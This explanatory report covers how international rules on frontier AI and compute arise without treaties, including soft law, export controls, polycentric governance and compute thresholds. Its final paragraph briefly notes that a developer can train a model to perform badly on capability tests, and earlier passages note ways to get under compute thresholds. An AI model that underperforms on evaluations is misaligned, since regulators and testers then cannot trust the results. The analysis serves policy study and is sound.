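# How International Rules on Frontier AI Models and Compute Are Made Without a Treaty

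## What a cross-border rule without a treaty is, and how to judge one

A cross-border rule without a treaty is a norm that applies to people in more than one country, though no treaty obliges their governments to follow it. Nearly all international rules on frontier models (the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time) and on compute (the processing power that trains and runs them) are of this kind. Ministers sign declarations, developers publish commitments, committees of engineers write test methods, and an office of the US Department of Commerce decides which chips may go to which countries. The penalties for breaking these rules range from none to prison, so the absence of a treaty is a poor guide to how much force a rule has.

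### What a treaty does, and why none covers frontier AI

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the document is called. Negotiators settle a text and representatives sign it, but for most important agreements a state consents to be bound only when it ratifies. Ratification often requires a vote in parliament, after which the state deposits a document recording its consent. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it to satisfy its terms. Each party must then perform it in good faith and may not use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state that has signed but not yet ratified has a lighter duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not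 join.

A treaty on chips would bind only the governments that consented to it, so one without the United States or China would miss most of the firms that build frontier models. Those firms could not join the treaty themselves, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only agreements between states. The treaty would affect a developer through whatever law its own government passed to carry it out.

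One treaty on AI does exist, a framework convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature at Vilnius after about two years of negotiation. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a think-tank study of the process, contrasts the convention's legal obligations with the soft-law instruments that came before. These obligations are broad, requiring each party to adopt or maintain measures that keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, a party may apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research on systems not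 yet available for use, the stage at which frontier models are trained. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that the convention "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI. The convention sets no limit on compute and no condition on who may use a model.

Even these duties are not yet in force. The convention takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The Union is not a member state of the Council, so no member state had ratified. Governments already have the reputational benefit of signing, and Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*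 (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, offers two explanations for why they have not ratified. Ratifying takes domestic work that signing does not, and entry into force would set up a conference of the parties, which could gradually turn vague principles into shared expectations.

If a text this general has got no further in two years, a treaty that capped training runs or rationed chips would be much harder to pass. Governments would also have to agree that such a treaty should exist. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked on 22 September 2026 for a multilateral framework to manage AI risk. Later that day, President Trump told the same assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. He repeated the point to Asia-Pacific leaders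 in November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose oversight within a UN framework. Some scholars doubt that a central body would be desirable at all. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) call consolidation premature because the technology changes too fast and forums with more countries agree on less. They prefer many overlapping forums, which is close to what political scientists call polycentric governance.

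### Compute, and the ways a model crosses a border

Governing compute is different from governing access to models because compute depends on physical goods. An advanced chip comes from one of a few factories, has a serial number and has to pass through customs somewhere. A trained model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers learned in training, and copying them costs almost nothing.

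Suppose a laboratory in Brazil wants to use a model built in California. It could do so by obtaining the model's weights. If the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its weights, the laboratory can download them and run the model on any machine with enough compute. Neither the developer nor the US government can recall the weights once they have been downloaded or stolen.

More often the laboratory sends requests over the internet to the developer's servers and receives answers, while the weights stay on those servers. The developer can check who the customer is, refuse service to whole countries, keep a record of use and close the account at any time. Sometimes a cloud company runs the model under an agreement with the developer, and either firm can then cut the customer off.

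The laboratory can also rent chips without having any shipped to Brazil. It pays a data-centre operator, perhaps in a third country, for time on processors and uses them to run an open-weight model or train its own. The operator knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but not necessarily what they use it for.

A rule that covers one of these ways can leave the others open. A ban on shipping chips to a country does not stop its residents from sending requests to a server abroad, and a duty on developers to vet their customers does not restrict who uses weights that anyone can download. Chip controls do restrict users of open-weight models to some extent, since they still need hardware to run the models, but only if the controls also cover rented chips.

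### Four routes to a rule

Lawyers usually sort rules into hard and soft law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) counts statutes and executive regulations as hard law and nearly everything else as soft law, including standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles. Soft law is too broad a category to be of much use for frontier AI, because different people write declarations, company codes and technical standards, and breaking each has different consequences.

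Soft law in the narrower sense means written norms that states or international organisations endorse without accepting a legal duty. Governments make these norms through summits, the G7, the OECD or the UN. The United States uses this route too, despite its hostility to global regulation. In June 2026, a US under secretary of state unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity at the meeting where the administration turned down a global framework (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including India, signed another declaration, on sensitive technologies and supply chains (Hindustan Times, *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*). A government that breaks such a text faces criticism and perhaps some loss of trust at the next negotiation, but no court can hear a complaint about the breach.

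An industry code is a set of commitments that several developers sign, sometimes with a public authority leading the drafting. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, for example, sixteen companies promised to publish policies on the severe risks of their models. The penalty for a breach is again mostly reputational, unless a law backs the code, as in the European Union. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, under which the European Commission can fine a model's provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

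Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, whose committees include company engineers, officials and academics. A standard sets out a detailed specification, test method or management procedure, and using it is voluntary. A firm that ignores a standard breaks no law, though it may lose a certificate and the customers who require it. A standard becomes mandatory when a regulator writes it into a binding rule, and if several countries adopt the same one, their laws converge without their signing a treaty. Faveri and colleagues point to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and report that firms are unsure which to follow.

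Export controls are hard law, but they are the law of one state. A government forbids the sale of specified goods, software or technology to specified places, users or uses unless the seller obtains a licence. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover American items wherever they are and some foreign-made products that depend on American technology. A manufacturer in Taiwan may therefore need a US licence to ship to Shanghai. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. BIS can also impose civil penalties and bar a firm from trading in US goods, which may well be the worse punishment for a chip company.

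### Obligation, precision, delegation, and conduct abroad

The words "hard" and "soft" each cover several properties. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates these into three dimensions for describing the legal character of international institutions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the actor, whose behaviour is then subject to scrutiny under general legal rules and procedures. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that third parties have authority to implement, interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

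Obligation, precision and delegation are all matters of degree, and each can vary without the others. Obligation ranges from an unconditional duty, through escape clauses and promises merely to "endeavour", to an express statement that the text is not binding. The least precise rules are so vague that nobody could determine whether a given act complies. Delegation of disputes ranges from courts with binding powers to plain bargaining. Scoring each dimension as high or low gives eight combinations, and Abbott and colleagues find real examples of all of them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is binding and precise but delegates little. Technical standards are precise but low in obligation and delegation. The Council of Europe's framework convention on national minorities is binding but imprecise, and it delegates little. The Council's AI convention would probably fall into the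 same category if it entered into force.

A high score does not prove that a rule is good. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, stress that states, firms and activists often prefer softer forms, so the signatories of a non-binding text may have preferred it to a treaty from the start. Soft rules can also harden. The ozone regime began in 1985 with a binding convention that urged action in general terms, and a precise protocol followed two years later.

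Precision, too, can either strengthen or weaken a rule. Abbott and colleagues compare a sign that reads "drive slowly" with a limit of 55 miles per hour. If drivers normally go 50 on that road and take "slowly" to mean ten less than normal, the vague sign slows them more. With an exact limit, everyone also knows where the loophole begins. But international rules seldom have a court behind them, and without one, the regulated parties interpret a vague rule for themselves, generally in their own favour.

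The three dimensions describe a rule's form and deliberately leave out its effects, because if legalization included compliance by definition, no one could investigate whether legalization produces compliance. Judging the rules on frontier AI therefore also requires asking a fourth question, whether actors outside the state of origin changed their conduct. For a text with many authors, the question is whether anyone did something they would not otherwise have done. This fourth question is the hardest to answer because people follow rules for reasons that have little to do with legal status, such as reputation or the hope that others will reciprocate. For example, a foreign company that stops buying American chips may be obeying an export control, or it may have found a cheaper supplier.

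A summit declaration and an export licence requirement get almost opposite results on this test. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration on AI safety. They included both the United States and China, which no later attempt at a treaty has achieved. They affirmed that developers of frontier systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and they resolved to work together on the risks. Obligation is low, since nobody signed or ratified the declaration as a treaty. Precision is also low, because the text has no threshold, required test or deadline, so a developer and its fiercest critic could both read it as supporting them. Delegation is limited to a promise to meet again. The declaration does better on the fourth question than its form would suggest, because Kerry and colleagues trace a network of government safety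 institutes in several countries to that meeting. Some of the institutes might have been created anyway, and creating an institute does not in itself change how companies behave.

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. Obligation is high for every seller within reach of US law and absent for the Chinese state, which did not consent to the rule. Precision is high on when a seller must apply, because the regulation gives performance figures that an engineer can check against a data sheet. It is much lower on how BIS will decide the application. Delegation is strong in that a standing agency applies the rule and prosecutors can enforce it. It is weak in that the same agency wrote the rule, Congress exempted the agency's export decisions from most of the ordinary court review of agency action, and a foreign buyer has no neutral third party to turn to.

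Conduct abroad changed quickly, though partly in the way the speed-limit example would predict. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, released versions just under the limit, and Chinese firms bought them until BIS revised the limit a year later.

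## Polycentric governance: the theory and its conditions

The case for many overlapping forums rests on polycentric governance, a theory much older than frontier AI. Under polycentric governance, many formally independent centres of decision make rules and adjust to one another. The theory grew out of a dispute over American suburbs, and its best evidence still comes from police forces, irrigation canals and forests. Those cases met conditions that AI may not, so the theory should be applied with some care to the handful of companies that build frontier models.

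### From suburbs to shared resources

In the 1950s, critics of American local government considered the many counties, cities and special districts in each metropolitan area chaotic and wanted to merge them into larger units. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) questioned that diagnosis in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*. They called the critics' ideal of a single dominant centre "Gargantua".

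Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who worked with them, later won the Nobel prize in economics. Her prize lecture, published as Ostrom (2010), *Beyond Markets and States*, quotes their definition of a polycentric area as one with "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". Only evidence can show whether those centres form a system. They do so to the extent that they take account of one another as competitors, make contracts and joint undertakings, or turn to a central mechanism to resolve conflicts.

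The centres described in 1961 were all public bodies. A decade later, Vincent Ostrom recalled in *Polycentricity* that he and his co-authors had used "political" to mean "governmental". Elinor Ostrom's *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010) also counts families, firms and international regimes as centres. Under her wider definition, a developer that writes its own safety rules is a centre of decision, even though the rules are supposed to restrain it.

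In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago, St. Louis and elsewhere. They found no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones in direct services to residents. In a study of 80 metropolitan areas, they found that departments rarely duplicated one another's work. But areas did better when only a few providers ran radio communications and crime laboratories, so the research supports a mixture of sizes. By analogy, many AI regulators might share a few expensive test laboratories.

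Part of the explanation was that dissatisfied residents could move and towns could switch contractors. Moving freed residents from bad policing, but when an AI developer moves its training to a permissive country, it escapes the rule while everyone else still bears the risk.

Elinor Ostrom's best-known work, *Governing the Commons* (1990), is about common-pool resources such as fisheries and groundwater, where outsiders are hard to exclude and whatever one person takes is unavailable to others. Economists had assumed that these resources needed either a private owner or government control. Ostrom collected cases in which users had managed them well or badly, and looked for rules that explained the difference. She found 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do, but no particular rule distinguished the successes from the failures.

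She did find broader regularities, which she called design principles. The arrangements that lasted had clear boundaries around both the resource and its legitimate users. Their rules suited local conditions and set what users contributed in proportion to what they received, and most of the people affected could help to change them. The monitors were users or answered to users. Penalties began very low and rose for repeat offenders, disputes had a cheap local forum, and governments recognised the users' right to make rules. Larger systems organised these functions in nested layers. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás later reviewed more than 100 studies that had assessed the principles and found that two-thirds supported them. That is decent evidence about what long-lived institutions have in common, but weaker evidence that copying the principles will make an institution last.

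Laboratory experiments come closer to isolating causes. Eight players each divided tokens between a shared resource and a market with a fixed return. A player who put *x* of *e* tokens into the resource earned *w*(*e* − *x*) + (*x*/*X*)*F*(*X*), where *w* is the fixed return, *X* the group's total investment and *F*(*X*) the resource's total yield. Investing more gives a player a bigger share of the yield, but past a certain point it lowers what everyone else's tokens earn. Game theory predicted that the group would invest 64 tokens in the resource, although it would have earned considerably more by investing 36. At first, groups whose players could not talk to each other invested more than 64.

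When the players could talk face to face, they agreed to invest less and mostly kept their promises, though nobody could enforce them. Players who could fine one another but not talk spent so much on fines that their net returns fell. Groups that discussed the problem and chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the optimum after paying for the penalties. In Colombia, Cardenas and colleagues ran a similar experiment with villagers who depended on forests. An imposed limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round, restrained them less than conversation did.

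### How independent centres could reach a stricter rule

Suppose that Japan and South Korea, without waiting for each other, each require developers to report any theft of model weights. Japan allows three days and South Korea allows thirty. After a year, officials compare the reports. The three-day reports came in time for other companies to protect themselves but left out most of the facts. The thirty-day reports were thorough but came too late. Both countries, and then Canada, settle on a short warning within three days followed by a full report. Meanwhile, developers have seen their rivals report on time. This makes them more willing to accept more intrusive rules, such as security inspections, because they expect their rivals to comply too.

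Ostrom describes a process in which centres experiment, monitor one another, learn and adopt better strategies. This process depends largely on trust. People accept a burden when they believe that most others are complying, and many look for ways out when they doubt it. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, Ostrom argues that policies adopted only at a global scale are unlikely to generate enough trust.

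Her climate paper lists five ways the process can go wrong, and most have an obvious counterpart in AI. Activity may leak to places with weaker rules, as when European emissions trading pushes factories abroad. Inconsistent policies make it costly to develop a product for several markets. Certifiers may be incompetent. A study she cites of 93 carbon projects found that in most cases the validating consultants lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked and spent only a few hours on each project. Firms may also exploit the way results are measured. Under the Kyoto Protocol's credit scheme, refrigerant makers could earn almost twice as much by destroying a by-product gas as by selling the refrigerant, and some appear to have made the gas just to destroy it. The last problem is free riding, which she calls an important threat to any system without an enforceable treaty.

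Her evidence that scattered efforts add up was thin when she wrote. She cited 1,026 American mayors who had pledged to cut emissions and a 2% fall in carbon dioxide in part of the European Union, but conceded that global emissions had not fallen much. The theory has been well tested on groups whose members can see one another, and extending it to the whole planet was a reasonable conjecture.

### Regime complexes and orchestration

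*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor 2011) describes international climate governance as a regime complex, a loosely coupled set of specific regimes. A regime complex lies between a single comprehensive institution with hierarchical rules and a scatter of unconnected institutions. In a 2010 draft, Keohane and Victor expected a comprehensive regime only where essentially all the most powerful actors have similar interests across a broad subject. On climate, those interests diverged, and governments formed small clubs, struck bilateral deals and used existing bodies. According to some studies, the ozone treaty did more to limit greenhouse gases than the Kyoto Protocol.

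The same test predicts a regime complex for frontier AI, since the United States rejects global regulation in principle and China accepts a UN framework. Keohane and Victor thought a regime complex could be better than any politically feasible comprehensive regime, because governments can adapt it as knowledge changes. Their conditions were that it should be coherent, effective, determinate (clear about what it requires), sustainable, accountable and sound in its use of knowledge. They also described forum-shifting, in which a government moves its agenda to whichever organisation suits it or abandons one that does not. For example, a state unhappy with safety language in one forum can put its effort into another that deals with investment.

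Many of the rules in such a complex come from private bodies. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, placed voluntary schemes for labour rights, human rights and the environment on a triangle whose corners are states, firms and non-governmental organisations. A scheme's position shows how large a part each played in running it. Most of the schemes arose because treaties and intergovernmental bodies had failed to regulate business adequately. Some firms had adopted largely symbolic codes to ward off binding rules, and critics exposed several as shams. Abbott and Snidal wanted governments to steer the system more actively and, above all, to support the better private standards. They called the shortage of such steering an "orchestration deficit".

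*Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes orchestration from delegation. A government that delegates gives an agent authority that it can take back, so it can choose the most capable agent and discipline it. An orchestrator lacks that control, so it looks for a body that already shares its aims and offers that body money, guidance or endorsement. For example, a government that cannot inspect a foreign developer might fund an independent laboratory that the developer is willing to admit.

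The weakness is that willing partners may not be capable. Foreign donors in post-war Kosovo worked through multi-ethnic groups committed to reconciliation, which people on every side of the conflict despised for refusing to take sides. Support can also reduce the supporter's influence. European governments helped their banks grow into national champions, which then depended less on those governments and lobbied to move supervision to the European level. A government that helps a domestic AI developer become a world leader may lose influence in the same way.

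Orchestration appeals to governments that would struggle to get a treaty through the legislature, because it attracts less notice from those who could block it. The case studies in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* found that states often welcome it as a way to govern "without creating strong institutions". The lack of strong institutions makes agreement easier, but some participants may like the arrangement because it cannot compel them.

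### Checking the conditions against frontier AI

Ostrom's mechanism needs repeated dealings, monitoring, graduated sanctions and some overarching rules. Frontier AI currently meets the first condition reasonably well. The leading developers deal with the same governments, cloud companies and rivals month after month, and there are few of them, which should help cooperation according to Mancur Olson's theory of small groups. But repetition restrains people only while they expect more rounds. Barrett (1999) notes that in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, decentralisation is "fatal to the collective good". If a developer believed, even wrongly, that the next breakthrough would put it permanently ahead, it would see itself as playing the last round, and cooperation could collapse.

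Some parts of frontier AI development are easier to monitor than others. A frontier training run takes thousands of chips, which are easier to track than software. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety policy, but outsiders cannot easily see whether its staff followed it during a training run. The irrigators Ostrom studied could check each other's water use by walking along the canal.

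The available penalties do not escalate in steps, because the mild and severe ones belong to different rules run by different authorities. A company that repeatedly cut corners on testing would not face a warning, then a small fine, then a large one, except perhaps inside the European Union. Governments that lack moderate penalties tend either to do nothing or to turn to penalties so drastic that they hesitate to use them. The laboratory results suggest a further problem. Sanctions worked best where the players had designed them, but most of the states and firms subject to American chip controls had no say in the sanctions they face.

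Overarching rules are the condition that international AI governance meets least well. The suburbs in the 1961 article were all subject to state and federal law, and the Californian water users Ostrom studied could go to court or ask the legislature for a new water district. No court can settle a dispute between the United States and China over a chip or a model. Contracts and national law can settle some disputes among friendly countries, so a polycentric system is more plausible among allies than between rivals.

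AI safety is also a different type of good from a fishery. Fishers who empty a lake ruin their own livelihood, so the people who must restrain themselves are also the people who suffer if they don't. Safety from an AI disaster is a public good, and nearly all of the billions of people who benefit from it neither build models nor help write the rules. This does not meet Ostrom's principle that those affected should help make the rules.

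### Total effort, the weakest link and the single best effort

How much a partial agreement achieves depends on how individual efforts combine. *Why Cooperate?* (2007), by the economist Scott Barrett, distinguishes three cases, summarised in a review by Anomaly (2009). Some global public goods need only a single best effort. If one country builds a system to deflect asteroids, everyone is safe. Others, such as slowing climate change, depend on total effort, so the big emitters matter and Monaco does not. Weakest-link goods depend on every country. The eradication of polio, for example, fails if a single country lets the virus survive.

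AI safety includes all three kinds of good. A reliable method for detecting a dangerous model would be a single-best-effort good, provided its inventor published it. Reducing everyday harms such as fraud depends on total effort, since each developer that improves its product prevents some of them. Keeping models that could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen out of public hands depends on the least careful developer. If five developers keep such models private and one publishes its weights, the restraint of the five achieves very little.

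A hypothetical example shows how much the overall risk depends on the last holdout. Six developers each have a 10% chance of a serious accident in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 46.9%. If five of the developers adopt a rule that cuts each one's chance to 1% and the sixth refuses, the overall chance falls to 1 − (0.99⁵ × 0.9), or 14.4%. If the sixth adopts the rule too, it falls to 5.9%.

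| Developers adopting the rule | At least one accident in a year | At least one in ten years | In a year, if accidents share one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 99.8% | 10% |
| Five of six | 14.4% | 78.9% | 10% |
| All six | 5.9% | 45.3% | 1% |

If accidents are independent, the first five adopters cut the yearly risk by about 32 percentage points, and the sixth can cut it by less than nine more. This is closer to a total-effort problem than to a pure weakest-link one, so a rule that covers most developers is well worth having. But once five have adopted it, the holdout accounts for two-thirds of the accidents expected each year, so persuading it matters more than further tightening by the others.

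Independence is a strong assumption, because developers use similar methods, buy the same chips and face the same attackers. The last column of the table assumes the opposite extreme, where every accident has the same underlying cause and anything that would cause an accident at a careful developer would also cause one at a careless developer. The overall risk then equals that of the most careless developer, so the first five adopters don't reduce it at all and the sixth brings the whole improvement. Reality is presumably somewhere in between. The more the developers' failures have in common, the more AI safety depends on the least careful participant, as polio eradication does.

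If the damage from an accident can be repaired, the number of accidents is what matters, and other developers can learn from each one. If a single accident would be irreversible, the relevant measure is the chance that any accident happens, which grows over time. At constant rates, there is still a 45.3% chance of such an accident within ten years even if every developer adopts the rule. To keep that chance below 5%, each developer would have to cut its yearly risk to about 0.085%. Nor could anyone wait to see which rules work. A careless developer with a 10% yearly risk has a 59% chance of avoiding an accident for five years, so a clean record is weak evidence that its rules work. Developers would have to learn from tests and near misses instead, which they may prefer to keep to themselves.

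Barrett's comparison of two treaties suggests how to deal with holdouts. The Montreal Protocol imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed outside once enough others had joined, which made staying out expensive. The Kyoto Protocol bound only 38 wealthy countries and let more than 150 others free-ride on their efforts. Anomaly objects that treaty design only partly explains the different results, because ozone-depleting chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. In AI, the nearest equivalent to the Montreal sanctions would be restricting chip sales to non-members. This would probably work better for a rule that requires a few weeks of testing than for one that makes a developer give up its lead. Weakest-link reasoning also gives strong states a reason to help weak ones, so a careful developer might benefit from giving away its security tools.

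### One central body, a treaty, or better links

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other international regimes to compare a single AI organisation with a fragmented landscape. They argued that a single organisation would have advantages in political power and efficiency, but risked being slow and brittle, and would find it difficult to make strict rules that many states would still join. A well-designed body might coordinate policy and stop states from picking whichever forum suited them, though they thought such forum shopping could sometimes be useful. They concluded that a good central regime for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist, and advised monitoring whether the fragmented system was organising itself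 or proving inadequate.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has made a more drastic proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a full draft of the agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and monitors those above 10²². Some existing models exceed the upper limit. Inspectors would monitor the chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, since better algorithms would otherwise make the limits less effective.

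Scher and colleagues argue that anything less than their plan would fail because developers it didn't restrain could carry on. They estimate that an American pause would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. These figures are rough, but the reasoning holds if one superintelligent system anywhere would be enough to decide the outcome. They acknowledge that the plan has drawbacks, including lost benefits, openings for authoritarian abuse and leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

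The opposing camp argues that separate rules can be compatible without being identical. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal to sort AI instruments into "anchors", which supply shared foundations, and "hooks", which build on them. For example, a table matching an American risk framework to an international management standard could show a firm that complying with one largely satisfies the other. At a meeting to discuss the proposal in April 2026, some participants said that the work of reconciling overlapping duties burdens small organisations most. Others warned that harmonisation can reduce rules to the weakest standard everyone will accept, so countries need room to set stricter ones.

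Climate policy offers evidence that this kind of order can emerge unplanned. *Order out of Chaos*, a network study of rules for managing carbon, found that private schemes were clearly anchored in public rules and that a hierarchy had formed among the private ones. Abbott (2013), in *Strengthening the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change*, suggests promoting such order by linking institutions, supporting weaker ones and encouraging new ones where there are gaps. Making the rules more coherent reduces duplication and confusion, but it does much less to constrain a developer that declines to follow any of them.

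The two camps disagree partly about the risk. Someone who expects recoverable accidents can accept 14.4% this year and hope to learn from them, but someone who expects an irreversible one cannot. They also disagree about how a treaty campaign affects other work in the meantime. Keohane and Victor feared that pursuing a comprehensive regime could divert attention from more practical work. Ostrom wanted an international climate treaty as soon as leaders could agree on one, and argued that doing nothing until then "maximizes the risk involved for everyone". Scher and colleagues also propose to build up to their agreement in stages. A reliable record of where the advanced chips are would help an export-control office long before any treaty came into force.

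## Setting the threshold: which models, chips and customers a rule covers

Drafters want rules to cover dangerous models and dangerous users, but they can seldom recognise either in advance, so they use measurable proxies for danger. For models, they have used training compute, capability test results and the developer's revenue. For hardware, they use the speed of the chip, and for customers, the country where a company has its head office. A developer or buyer can often change what is measured without changing the risk.

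### Training compute

Training compute is a practical threshold because a developer can calculate it before training starts. For most language models, it is roughly 6*ND* FLOP, where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or a fragment of one) and *D* is the number of tokens it processes in training. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024 with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta could have given a regulator this figure months before anyone could test the model.

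Compute is also easier to track than software, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that the power a large training run consumes makes it easier to detect. The best-known lines are these:

| Rule | Line | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce it and to report incidents | In force |
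| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Export licence for unpublished weights | Rescinded November 2026, after 18 months without enforcement |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports | In effect since January 2026 |

European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ in December 2023, roughly the level of the best models then available, so it covered the leading models from the start. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, puts GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at that level. Two months earlier, the Biden administration had issued an executive order with a threshold of 10²⁶, above any model then known. California's legislature adopted the same figure after President Trump revoked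 the order. BIS also used 10²⁶ in the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and model weights. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, BIS did not believe in January 2025 that any existing model met its criteria.

The European figure creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The Commission may also change the figure, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. It was still 10²⁵ when Ansari reviewed the rules in April 2026, although Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, beginning by January 2027.

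These rules rely on developers to report their own figures, and Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check them. A developer could divide a training run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees the total. It could also fine-tune somebody else's model, meaning train it further on a smaller set of data. The rules count fine-tuning differently. SB 53 adds it to the compute of the original run. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. The Diffusion Rule exempted a closed model built on open weights if the extra training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher.

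The Diffusion Rule also had a threshold that could rise without an amendment. It exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the largest open-weight model, presumably because restricting a model's weights achieves little when people can download stronger ones for free. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have raised the threshold in American law by releasing an open-weight model trained with more compute than any before it.

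### How a fixed line ages

According to Ansari, the compute used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it grows 64-fold in three years, so a threshold set at the frontier in late 2023 would by late 2026 cover models trained with one sixty-fourth of the compute of the largest. Many of these models would come from smaller companies and be well behind the state of the art. Raising the threshold would solve that problem.

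Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold over time, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continued for three years, a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²³. The plausible range gives 7 × 10²² to 1.7 × 10²⁴, so even the slowest rate implies a sixfold fall. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the rate for dangerous skills such as hacking could be quite different.

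Newer evidence from China is less exact but supports the same conclusion. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the Chinese developer Moonshot credits the gains in its Kimi K3 model to changes in architecture. Anthropic says it caught Moonshot and other Chinese developers distilling its models (training their own models on the outputs of a stronger one) without permission. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3. Better architecture and distillation both improve a model without a matching rise in its own training compute, so a compute threshold would understate either gain.

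Compute still matters. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on remote computing to have a major impact on pre-training, the long first stage that builds a model's basic abilities.

Whether the EU should raise its threshold to 10²⁶ therefore depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to monitor the few most capable models should rise with them. But if the aim is to cover any model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, the threshold should fall every year, until it covers university laboratories and becomes unworkable. A single number cannot serve both aims. Raising it spares small firms, but models with a given dangerous capability will fall below the threshold sooner.

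### Tested capability and revenue

A capability test comes closer to what drafters care about. Testers can check whether a model can break into a well-defended network, however much compute went into it. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so the duties start late, perhaps after the developer has used the model internally or someone has stolen its weights. The result also depends on the testers, since a model that fails with one team may succeed with another that has better tools. And a developer that knows the questions can train its model to do badly on them.

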